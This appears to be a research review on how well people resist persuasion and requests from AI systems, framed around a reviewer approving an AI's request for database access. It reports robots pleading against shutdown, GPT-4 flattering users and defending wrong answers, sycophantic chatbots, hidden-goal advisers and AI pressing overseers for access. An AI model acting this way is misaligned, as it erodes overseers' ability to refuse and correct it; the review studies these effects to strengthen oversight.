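Listing sponsored books first in a chat made little difference. The effect was large only when the chatbot argued for the books, and the warning and labels didn't significantly reduce it. Only 22.3% of people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot, and 14.6% of those who talked with the covert one, reported noticing any bias.

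Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had made people want the books it recommended, because people who had only gone along with it would have taken the money. But most people in every group took the dollar, so the choice of title probably mattered little to them. Sponsorship was also random, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit someone as any other.

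After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot and by about 1 point in the search group. A few people evidently minded being steered, but most of those who had kept their book still kept it.

### Handing over personal details

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who signed a petition also had to give their name and email address, so the AI got an extra 13 to 20 people in every 100 to disclose personal details. The details went to a real campaign group, often for a cause the signers already supported, and few of them had a strong reason to refuse.

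The malicious chatbots described earlier made requests closer to the kind people should refuse, since their purpose was to extract personal information. Some people gave them invented answers, which is a form of resistance but would look like compliance in a simple count of disclosures. Researchers therefore need to check whether the answers are true when they measure how well people protect their information.

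### What small stakes can show

People had little to lose from most of the real requests and offers in these experiments. They risked a pound, a few dollars or an e-book that most would have swapped for a dollar, and the app that people installed in the WhatsApp study was harmless. People who agreed may just not have minded. Giving to Save the Children isn't a failure of resistance either, so a rise in donations doesn't show how often people grant requests they should refuse.

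Higher stakes could lead people to think for longer, check the AI's claims or ask someone else. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's persuasiveness may differ for large or recurring donations. But people sometimes comply even when they have something to lose. In the phone experiments, nearly all the students handed a stranger their unlocked phones, although most of them used their phones for banking.

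In the shopping problems from Sabour and colleagues and the warden experiment, people did have good reasons to reject the AI's advice. Without warnings, the advisers with hidden goals in the warden experiment usually succeeded, and people moved to a harmful product about 60% of the time in the shopping problems. Both used invented scenarios, so they show that people often fail to recognise bad advice, but not that people would follow it if doing so would seriously harm them.

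Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically solve this by causing real harm. But researchers can make a harmless request look risky, as the phone experimenters did. For example, an AI system could ask participants for a file they believe is confidential.

Even then, a participant would differ from the billing reviewer, whose job includes refusing and who starts out opposed to the request. In an exploratory analysis of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but raised signatures mostly among those who did. The AI seems to have been better at getting willing people to act than at getting reluctant people to comply.

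## How people argue back when the other side is an AI system

Most research on why people grant requests they expected to refuse involves humans asking humans. Whether the findings carry over to AI systems depends partly on how people respond to requests from a machine, which they could plausibly resist more or less than requests from a person.

People might resist a machine more than a person because refusing it should have no social consequences. If they comply with strangers mainly because saying no is awkward, they have little reason to comply with software, which can't be embarrassed. The billing reviewer could close the chat in mid-sentence without being rude to anyone.

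But people might also lower their guard, because they don't suspect a machine of having an agenda or see no point in arguing with it. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* starts from the idea that people don't think artificial agents have their own goals, and so focus more on how a machine does something than on why. Its several studies, with 1,668 people in total, found that this affects whether people comply with a machine's messages. Such a reviewer would ask how an AI system will search a database but might forget to ask why it needs access to all of it.

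Both expectations could be right, because the argument about awkwardness concerns compliance and the argument about a lowered guard mostly concerns persuasion. A reviewer might find it easy to refuse an AI system but also be easily persuaded by it, and her ease in refusing wouldn't help much if the system had already persuaded her not to refuse.

### Refusing a machine

People were polite to computers long before computers could hold a conversation. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave kinder ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a different computer or on paper.

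Later experiments tested whether people would switch off a robot that objected. In *"Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!"* (2007), Bartneck and colleagues had people play a game with a robot and then turn it off while it begged them not to. People hesitated about three times as long when the robot had been clever and agreeable as when it had been neither. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann and colleagues let people choose whether to turn the robot off. Of the 43 people who heard a small humanoid robot plead to stay on, 13 left it on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot said nothing. Some who left it on felt sorry for it, and others just said that it had asked them to.

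Refusing a machine can therefore still be a little awkward. But most people did refuse, and leaving the robot running required nothing of them. With only 43 people, the true share who would comply could plausibly be from 19% to 45%. Even the top of that range is far below compliance with the human requesters in the phone experiments, but the requests were too different for a fair comparison. A robot with a body and a voice also probably has more social presence than a chat window.

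People hesitated longest when a previously businesslike robot suddenly objected, perhaps because the plea was so unexpected. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people rated humanlike AI agents more highly but were more likely to follow the ones that sounded robotic. In the first experiment, people answered trivia questions before seeing the AI's response, so they may have followed the robotic version because it seemed more reliable rather than because it was harder to refuse.

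### Listening instead of arguing

The best evidence that people lower their guard comes from experiments that changed only who people thought they were talking to. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes work with Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite of the participant's initial opinion.

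People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more.

Tomaino's explanation is that people argue partly to change the other side's mind, so they don't bother when an AI's position seems fixed. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. But arguing also makes people think of reasons that strengthen their own position, so people who only listen miss this protection against persuasion.

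Three further results support this account. When the researchers told participants the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when the researchers gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. When participants received a single message they couldn't answer, the AI was no longer more persuasive than the supposed human.

Because the researchers assigned the label and one model wrote every reply, the difference must come from what people believed about their partner. It is less certain that arguing less made people easier to persuade. Telling someone that an AI can be persuaded may also make it seem less sure of its facts, which could weaken its influence regardless of how much people argue. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the label gave the AI no advantage in one-way messages, where nobody could reply.

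Tomaino describes the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell how much the belief matters in practice. The topic, when to exercise, is also one that few people care deeply about. A reviewer who must justify her decisions has a reason to defend her view even if she thinks the system will never change its position. She also only has to decide whether to approve the request, not win a debate.

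### Other tests of what people believe about their partner

A second conversational experiment found no such difference. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that talking with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories and other doubtful ideas whether people thought their partner was a machine or a person. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports nearly 1,000 participants and concludes that a compelling message matters most.

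The findings may conflict because the topics differ. Someone discussing exercise can defend a preference indefinitely with reasons from their own life. Specific evidence is more likely to leave a believer in a conspiracy theory without a reply, whether their partner seems to be a human or an AI. Another possible explanation is that the effect Tomaino describes is real but too small to show up reliably.

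In the experiment behind *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people took part in short debates against either a human or GPT-4. The American magazine Reason reports that about three quarters of those who faced the AI identified it correctly, and that people who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view. The researchers speculated that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. However, they didn't assign people's beliefs about who they were debating, so some people may have been impressed by the arguments first and then concluded that only an AI could have produced them.

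AI systems aren't always more persuasive than humans. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people read or discussed arguments about controversial civil policies in Hebrew, and their opinions changed by similar amounts whether the arguments came from a language model or a human. Because the model and the humans produced different arguments, a difference in argument quality could have hidden an opposite difference in how people responded to AI.

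### Labels on AI messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested whether people resist a message more when they are told that an AI wrote it. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that it came from an AI model, told others that it came from a human policy expert, and gave the rest no source. The messages shifted people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages shifted their views.

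This agrees with Tomaino's result for messages that people can't answer. It doesn't show whether a label matters in a conversation, where his results suggest a label could make people easier to persuade by discouraging them from arguing. Labels may still be worth having because people have an interest in knowing what they are talking to, but they shouldn't count as a defence against persuasion.

Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive even to one-way messages opposing their views when they thought an AI had written them, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. Someone can be more willing to hear an opposing argument and still reject it, so these findings don't necessarily contradict those of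 Gallegos and colleagues.

The belief that AI is less intent on persuasion was often wrong in the experiments in this literature, because researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. It might be accurate for an assistant with no stake in the answer. The billing system has something like a stake, because it needs the reviewer's approval to finish its task.

### When a chatbot disagrees

A University of Michigan study seems at first to contradict Tomaino's results. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, a reprint of the university's announcement, describes how Atakan Atamer, Olivia Pinto and colleagues gave each of 482 US adults one of three imaginary dilemmas with no right answer. The dilemmas were about a conflict between a partner and family, whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and whether to voice a preference that one's friends didn't share. People made a choice,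 rated how strongly they believed in it, and then received an AI response that either supported or challenged their reasoning.

People became more confident in their choice when the AI agreed with them, but their confidence did not fall significantly when it disagreed. Instead, they were more likely to see the AI as machine-like and poor at understanding emotions, and were less interested in using it for similar conversations.

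If about half of the 482 people in the Michigan study met disagreement, the study was large enough to detect anything but a small average drop in confidence. But a few people might have reconsidered while others became more stubborn, and the average might not show this. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 304 people, addresses this problem by separately counting those who move towards the AI's position, stay where they are, or move away from it.

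The length of the exchange is one reason both results can hold. The Michigan participants received a single response, and Tomaino found that an AI had no advantage over a supposed human when people couldn't reply. In a conversation, the AI can answer whatever made someone dismiss its first message. A person who thinks a chatbot doesn't understand forgiveness might change her mind after it responds sensibly to the details of her case.

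The two studies also made different comparisons. Tomaino compared a supposed AI with a supposed human, while the Michigan researchers compared an AI that agreed with one that disagreed. Perhaps a single challenge from a human stranger wouldn't have lowered anyone's confidence either. In that case, a single message from an AI could be fairly unpersuasive but no less persuasive than one from a person.

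How easily people dismiss a machine's opinion also depends on the subject. They can easily dismiss its opinion about a cheating partner because it has never had a partner, but they would find this harder with a database fault, which they expect a machine to understand. The Michigan result is therefore not much reassurance for the billing reviewer.

If someone is already inclined to approve a request, an AI system that praises their reasoning may remove their last doubts, and they are unlikely to notice any persuasion because nobody has disagreed with them. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) reports that people who discussed a personal conflict with an affirming AI became 25% more convinced that they were right than people who talked with one that didn't affirm them. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, repair the situation or change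 their behaviour. This comparison alone can't show whether the affirming AI raised people's confidence or the other one lowered it, but the Michigan results suggest that agreement caused most of the difference.

### Seeing another AI agent agree

An approval chat may include more than one AI system. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested whether people conform to an AI agent that changes its mind in front of them. An AI persuader encouraged 480 people, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, to eat more regular or more balanced meals. A quarter of them talked with the persuader alone. For the rest, a second AI agent called Yuu joined the conversation, and the persuader tried to persuade it too.

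Yuu began by raising doubts. In two groups, it said on the third of five turns that it now agreed, while in another group it never did. The researchers also varied whether Yuu and the participant first had a friendly five-turn chat without the persuader.

Participants' attitudes changed more when Yuu accepted the persuader's case, and most when participants had chatted with Yuu first. When Yuu remained unconvinced, it limited how much their attitudes changed. Participants' acceptance also rose at the moment Yuu agreed, as one would expect if they were following its example.

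Factors other than conformity could also explain this result. Once Yuu agreed, it also spoke positively about healthy eating and said it intended to act on those opinions, so participants heard extra arguments for the same conclusion. Before the experiment, they had practised judging whether an agent had been persuaded, and had to get at least seven of ten examples right, which would have made Yuu's change of mind hard to miss. Few people oppose healthy eating, so participants also had little reason not to agree.

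Sasaki and Inaba review earlier experiments with robots, which gave mixed results. In one by Brandstetter and colleagues, people did not significantly conform when robots simply stated wrong opinions. Salomons and colleagues did find conformity to a group of robots in a different version of the task, and Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed while adults mostly resisted. Fujiwara and colleagues found that adding persuaders who all argued for the same side made people feel alienated and persuaded fewer of them.

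Yuu may have been more effective than another persuader because it started out on the participant's side. If a second AI agent in the billing chat shared the reviewer's worry about privacy and then said it was satisfied, she might take that as a sign that her worry had been dealt with. That would be reasonable if the agent had checked the request independently. But in this experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote the lines of both the persuader and Yuu. Agreement between two copies of one model is weak evidence because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

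### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

In all of these experiments, AI was used to change people's minds. In a study at the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, people instead used GPT-4 as an assistant, and the persuasion began when they questioned its answers. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes the research, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues. The 72 consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The study logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant.

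Many of the prompts asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify what it had suggested. The researchers classified the tactics in its replies and found that they escalated in three stages:

1. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 restated it with more statistics and supporting information.
2. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and stressed its effort and transparency, but kept the same conclusion.
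3. If the questions continued, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its relationship with the consultant.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 produced large amounts of data and analysis that the consultants hadn't asked for, which could overwhelm their judgement. This resembles the high density of claims in the political experiments, although GPT-4 had not been instructed to persuade.

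Some of what the researchers counted as persuasion is hard to distinguish from a helpful answer. If a consultant asks for a justification, a good assistant gives more reasons, shows its calculations and apologises for its errors. One of the study's examples is GPT-4's reply to a consultant, "You are correct in your assessment", which may have been flattery or simply true. The pattern is worrying because GPT-4 reportedly kept defending its suggestions even when they were wrong.

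Walsh gives no figure for how often that happened, or for how often consultants gave in. Randazzo says that the human is persuaded "or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but counting tactics in GPT-4's messages can't distinguish between those two outcomes. The study provides good evidence of how GPT-4 replied to questions but little evidence of how well people resisted, and its relevance to human oversight depends on how well they resisted.

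The study also lacks a comparison group. To show that questioning GPT-4 backfires, researchers would need similar consultants who checked its answers another way, such as by working through the figures themselves. A group that questioned a human colleague would also help, because people defend their recommendations when challenged too.

Choosing a brand to invest in is partly a matter of judgement, so it isn't always clear when GPT-4 should have backed down. In an earlier experiment at the firm, some of the same researchers used a similar problem that had a right answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports that consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those who worked without AI. GPT-4 therefore misled people on such tasks, but some of them may have copied its answer without questioning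 it.

Accounts of the study's size differ. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244 consultants. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who had tried to validate GPT-4's output, so they may be a subset of the 244. If so, about 70% of the consultants never questioned GPT-4's answers in a way the researchers counted, which might be a bigger problem than how GPT-4 responded to those who did.

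Each time the consultants challenged the AI system, it gave a longer and more insistent reply. By Tomaino's reasoning, pushing back should also have protected the consultants, because they had to think of reasons for their own view. Arguing with an AI system may therefore strengthen both a person's position and the case against it, and neither study measured which effect is larger.

Whether arguing back helps people resist persuasion probably depends on what they say. A consultant who writes "I think the children's brand is the better investment because its margins are rising" has given a reason of her own, while one who only asks "Are you sure?" gets more arguments from the AI without having strengthened her own view. The consultants asked for clarification or justification in many of their prompts, and the billing reviewer did so in most messages.

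### Whether the AI system can change its mind

Not all AI systems defend their answers the way GPT-4, first released in March 2023, did. Bozdag (2026) reports in *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* that language models change their stated position when people argue with them, on both matters of opinion and misinformation, and move further as the conversation goes on. Under persuasion, they may also drop an earlier position or stop following their safety policies. The people in Tomaino's pilot studies were therefore wrong if they thought that argument could move no AI, although the model in the main experiments had instructions to keep opposing participants.

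Models also differ in how consistently they reject false claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven language models in which a user kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. The most resistant model affirmed the false statement in 0.08% of its responses, and the least resistant in 12.3%. Some models alternated unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

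A model should never accept that a square has five sides. But in the consultants' study, GPT-4 reportedly held on to wrong answers as well. Testing a model only with false claims can't reveal this problem.

For the billing reviewer, the system's persistence is therefore poor evidence of whether its request is justified. It may hold firm because the fault requires the whole database, or because it defends whatever it proposed first. If it backs down, that may be because a sample would do, or only because she insisted, in which case the overcharging could go ahead. To find out which, she has to check the facts outside the conversation.

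## Whether warnings, training and advance decisions help

A reviewer can't check every claim an AI system makes, so her employer might also try to make her harder to persuade. It could warn her, let her practise, send her on a course, or have her decide beforehand what she will refuse. Each could make her better at telling bad requests from good ones, or just make her refuse more of both.

### Knowing that a persuader is coming

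A warning gives people a reason to think of objections before they hear the other side. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which researchers told people, at most 15 minutes ahead, that they would receive a message opposing their views. The table shows how the warning changed agreement with the message, in Cohen's d. Negative numbers mean warned people agreed less.

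| When researchers measured agreement | Effect of the warning (d) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| After the message, main analysis | −0.38 | 17 |
| After a message on something that would soon affect people | −0.92 | 6 |
| After a message on something that mattered less to them | −0.01 | 6 |
| After the message, if a task had distracted people before it | +0.20 | 3 |
| Before the message arrived | +0.37 | 20 |

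A d of −0.38 means that a randomly chosen warned person would agree with the message less than a randomly chosen unwarned person about 61% of the time. In seven studies, warned people still ended up slightly closer to the message's position than people who had received neither a warning nor a message (d = 0.21).

Warnings worked best when people had something at stake. In several of these experiments, students heard about an unwelcome university policy that would start either immediately or years later, and the warning helped mainly those who were told it would start immediately. The figure of −0.92 probably overstates the effect, because two small experiments by Chen and colleagues found very large effects of −2.31 and −2.70. A rough recalculation without them gives about −0.6, which is still sizeable.

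Warnings seem to work by making people think, since people who had to solve puzzles or do other tasks between the warning and the message gained no detectable protection. Having a few free minutes before the message didn't help in general, but it did when the topic mattered to people. Resistance was also strong in three studies that asked people to write down their thoughts after the warning. A warning that appears while the billing reviewer is handling three other chats may therefore do little, and she would probably benefit more from writing down her objections before she reads the system's case.

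People who were still waiting for the message shifted their views towards it, especially if they expected it to come from an expert (d = 0.71). Wood and Quinn think people who expect to lose an argument give way early to avoid feeling gullible later. When researchers cancelled the message, the shift largely disappeared. Telling a reviewer that an AI system out-argues champion debaters might therefore make her more likely to agree at first, although most of these experiments used topics people cared little about.

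General warnings don't seem to help people tell good arguments from bad ones. Wood and Quinn found no sign that the strength of a message's arguments changed the effect of a warning, though they had few studies in which to look for a difference. They explain the effect of warnings by saying that warned people look for reasons to keep the view they already have. If the reviewer's first view is wrong, a warning could make her defend it more strongly.

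Warnings about a particular conversation can be more selective. In the warden experiment, private alerts based on what the adviser was doing reduced the influence of advisers with hidden goals much more than that of honest ones. Labels identifying the writer as an AI and notices telling people they may refuse don't include this information, and neither has had much effect.

All of the studies in the meta-analysis measured attitudes, so they don't show whether warned people also refuse more requests.

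### Practising against weak arguments

Inoculation exposes people to a weak version of an argument so that they can resist a stronger one later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. William McGuire and his collaborators tested this in the early 1960s with beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing teeth after every meal. People who had never heard an objection to these beliefs gave them up easily. Reading objections along with answers to them protected people better than reading more reasons to hold the belief.

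Inoculation, unlike a simple warning, gives people something to say in reply. *A Meta-Analysis of Research Testing Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) found that it increased resistance to persuasion, with an average d of 0.43 compared with no preparation and 0.22 compared with reading arguments that support people's existing views.

More recent versions teach people to recognise manipulative techniques instead of answering particular arguments. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues showed people short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dilemmas. Across six randomised experiments with more than 6,000 participants, the videos made people better at spotting these techniques in invented posts. When they ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, the share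 of viewers who could identify a technique rose by about 5 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves judgement or only increases suspicion. If people rate both true and false headlines 10 points less reliable after training, they haven't become better at telling them apart. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed earlier experiments with online games and found mostly this pattern. Simchon and colleagues (2025) later combined 33 experiments in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* and found that people became better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without becoming more suspicious overall. The larger analysis deserves more weight, though some of its authors helped to develop these interventions.

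The protection also fades. *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance against Misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) found that the effects of texts and videos could last about a month, while those of games faded sooner. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the protection last longer.

A social media post can't answer a reader's objection, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about live conversation. The quiz experiment is more direct evidence. People in it learned with practice to reject more of Claude's wrong advice but little of its right advice. A company could train its reviewers in a similar way by having an AI system argue for a mixture of good and bad requests, then telling each reviewer which ones she should have refused.

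### Thinking that only other people are fooled

Warnings and training may not help people who think they don't need them. Most people think they are harder to manipulate than others, which psychologists call an illusion of invulnerability. The students who predicted that they would refuse to hand over their phones seem to have made a similar mistake.

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught students to distinguish advertisements that featured a genuine expert from those that featured someone who only looked like one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. In the first experiment, the lesson made advertisements with fake experts less persuasive and those with genuine experts more persuasive. In a second experiment, the lesson also worked on new advertisements, after a delay and outside the laboratory.

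In the third experiment, the researchers told some students that people like them were vulnerable to fake experts. They had other students judge an advertisement, then pointed out that anyone who had found it convincing had been fooled. Only the students who had seen their own mistake became clearly more resistant to the fake experts. The warning alone was not enough, probably because students assumed that it applied to other people.

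This is some of the best evidence that training can improve people's judgement and not just make them agree less, because the lesson had opposite effects on honest and dishonest appeals. But the students only rated advertisements, and they learned an unusually simple rule. A reviewer has no equally quick way to tell whether a billing fault is real.

An employer could copy the method by planting a bad request among real ones and showing the reviewers who approved it what they had missed. Most reviewers might learn something, since few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the planted command. But the experiment did not test whether seeing the mistake made people more careful afterwards.

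### Strangers asking for keys

Social engineering attacks get people to hand over access instead of breaking into a system. Security researchers' experiments on these attacks measure whether people comply with a live requester, which most research on warnings and inoculation doesn't. In Bullée, Montoya and colleagues' *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), researchers gave a random half of 118 employees information about social engineering and how to respond to it. Then 31 people playing offenders visited all the employees' offices and asked for their office keys.

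Of the trained employees, 37.0% handed their keys to a stranger, compared with 62.5% of the others. Those percentages fit 20 out of 54 people and 40 out of 64. The difference is 25.5 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 43 points.

*Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's later summary for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), puts the figure for untrained people at 59%, perhaps because it includes more people. It also reports that the improvement disappeared when more time passed between the information campaign and the visit. The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) also concludes from his research that education works only if the attack follows fairly soon.

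Bullée, Montoya and colleagues' *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016) gives the most specific figures on how soon the benefit fades. Callers told 48 university researchers that their computers were sending spam and asked them to install a program from an unfamiliar website. Some had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." Of those called a week later, 1 of 11 complied, compared with 6 of 11 called after two weeks and 12 of 26 people with no training.

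These results are only weak evidence that the protection disappears completely within a fortnight. Bullée and colleagues report that the one-week group differed significantly from both other groups, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for each comparison, just outside the usual threshold. The researchers also counted people as trained only if they remembered the materials, and moved those who didn't into the untrained group, so the comparison was no longer properly random. Still, everyone in the two-week group remembered the campaign and more than half complied anyway, so people who know about a danger evidently don't always recall it during a call.

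Larger studies of phishing give little reason to expect big, lasting gains from standard training. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Training lowered the average failure rate by less than two percentage points. Employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it longer ago. The benefit may have faded within weeks, or the course may never have had much effect.

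More active training may work better. For a doctoral dissertation, Chen tested two workplace anti-phishing courses, one of which used role-play. People who took either course reported more of the test emails than untrained colleagues did, but only the role-play course made people more willing to seek help than untrained colleagues were. Reporting a suspicious message is useful because it involves someone else, whereas silently ignoring it protects only the recipient.

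The experiments with keys and phone calls can't show whether people got better at telling impostors from genuine requesters, because everyone who asked was an impostor. A trained employee who refused to hand over her keys might also have refused a genuine caretaker. A few extra refusals may matter little in an office, but a reviewer who delays an urgent repair could harm customers.

### Learning how a language model works

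Ordinary security training teaches people little about AI systems. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word in a sentence, imitate sample answers, and choose the response that a reward system would score highest. Some exercises include biased or manipulative text, and in one, participants select persuasive messages about losing weight.

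The preregistered experiment had 274 American participants. Half completed the tutorial, and the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three AI agents: one that asked for a donation to Save the Children, one that tried to get money out of them by any means and for no particular cause, or a booking assistant that promoted certain hotels. Participants could spend up to $100, but they knew the money was imaginary.

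People who completed the tutorial had 42% lower odds of going along with the AI (odds ratio 0.58). If half of untrained people went along, about 37% of trained people would. The effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.96, or 0.34 to 0.99 after adjusting for which agent people met. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

Agreement fell for the charity and the hotels as well as for the malicious agent, which was only after money. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build general resistance without teaching people to distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. There are slight signs that it did help people tell them apart. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity on average ($72 compared with $62) and less to the malicious agent ($43 compared with $61). But these averages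 are weak evidence, because few people paid the malicious agent at all and the tutorial may have changed who agreed to pay as well as how much they gave.

It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The tutorial may have affected people in a way the questionnaires didn't measure, or made them more cautious for a few minutes.

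The experiment also did not directly test whether people had become better at recognising persuasion. The tutorial group rated the hotel assistant as more persuasive, which might mean that they noticed its tactics or that they found its advice convincing. The inoculation videos improved recognition, but nobody then tested whether viewers would refuse requests for money or access. Recognising a tactic helps only if the person then resists it. A reviewer may know that the system is flattering her and still approve the request because she wants the conversation to end.

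To separate noticing manipulation from resisting it, researchers could ask people during a conversation what the AI is trying to do, then record whether they grant its request. If training raised the share who noticed manipulation but not the share who refused, practice in refusing would be more useful than further lessons about tactics.

### Deciding before the conversation

An if-then plan links a specific situation to a specific response, as in "If the system asks for more access than I have approved, I will close the chat and check the error logs." Peter Gollwitzer, the psychologist who developed the idea, argues that such a plan makes people notice the situation sooner and respond almost automatically, so they don't have to work out what to do while someone is pressing them for an answer.

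Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found that people who made if-then plans were more likely to reach their goals (d = 0.65). Most of these goals concerned activities such as exercise, study or medical checks, so people had to overcome forgetfulness or reluctance rather than another person's counterarguments. Published averages of this kind also tend to overstate the effect, as the research on ego depletion showed.

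In *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Repeated Implementation Intention Formation on Adolescent Smoking Initiation* (Conner, Grogan and colleagues, 2019), pupils in English schools repeatedly planned how they would turn down offers of cigarettes. Fewer of them later tried smoking than pupils in schools that received a different programme. But the pupils who made plans also received anti-smoking messages, and the researchers measured smoking without observing any refusals. The trial also can't show whether such plans help people judge which offers to refuse, since a pupil should refuse every cigarette.

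Commitments work differently, by making it uncomfortable for people to change their minds. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, had people compare the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. People who had already written down their own answer followed the group much less often. The protection was weaker when they wrote on a pad that they immediately wiped clean. The foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request precedes a larger one, exploits the same desire for consistency, but here that desire helps people stick to their own judgement.

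In that experiment, people's first answers were usually right, so it made sense to stick to them. But a commitment would make people just as likely to stick to a wrong answer. If the reviewer tells her team on Monday that she will never open the customer database to the system, she may find it hard to back down on Friday when a repair requires it. Her announcement would make her less likely to agree to any request for the database, including justified ones.

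If-then plans can be more selective, depending on what people plan to do. The plan "If it asks for the whole database, I will refuse" has the same defect as the announcement. With the plan "If it gives me a deadline, I will look up the billing schedule before I reply", she approves the request if the deadline is real and refuses it if the system invented it. This plan requires her to remember to check, but not to resist the argument.

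None of these experiments tested a plan or a public commitment against a requester who keeps answering objections, as an AI system can. The students who predicted that they would refuse to write an essay didn't face such a requester either. An AI system might respond to a plan by explaining why this case is an exception, and some cases are. A test would assign reviewers to a plan, a public commitment or neither, then have an AI system argue with them for ten minutes about requests they should grant and requests they should refuse.

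## Whether oversight can rest on one person's judgement in the moment

Warnings, training and advance plans may help the billing reviewer refuse bad requests, but they still leave the whole decision to her. Her employer could instead depend less on that decision. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some overseers decide during a conversation with the AI system they oversee, or just after it.
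2. People overestimate how readily they would refuse a request.
3. AI systems are more persuasive in text than skilled humans are.
4. The job adds earlier approvals, familiarity, tiredness and haste.
5. One person's refusal in the moment is therefore a weak safeguard.

"Weak" means that this safeguard would let through too many bad requests for a company to rely on it alone to prevent serious harm, though a reviewer who stops nine out of ten is still very useful.

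The premises come from separate experiments, and nobody has tested them together in a real oversight job. Unlike most of the people in those experiments, overseers have training and the authority to refuse, have more at stake, and can end the conversation.

### Who decides in conversation

Many overseers never talk with the system. An auditor who reads its logs a week later may miss something, but the system can't answer his objections, so the argument doesn't apply to him. It applies better to people who supervise AI agents while the agents work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who pursue their own goal, judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, and repeatedly approve prompts so that the agent can continue. Most of these prompts contain no argument for approval, but a user who asks for a reason will usually get one.

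No one knows how many overseers are in the billing reviewer's position. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems at work. But the first premise is only that some overseers decide this way, which is clearly true.

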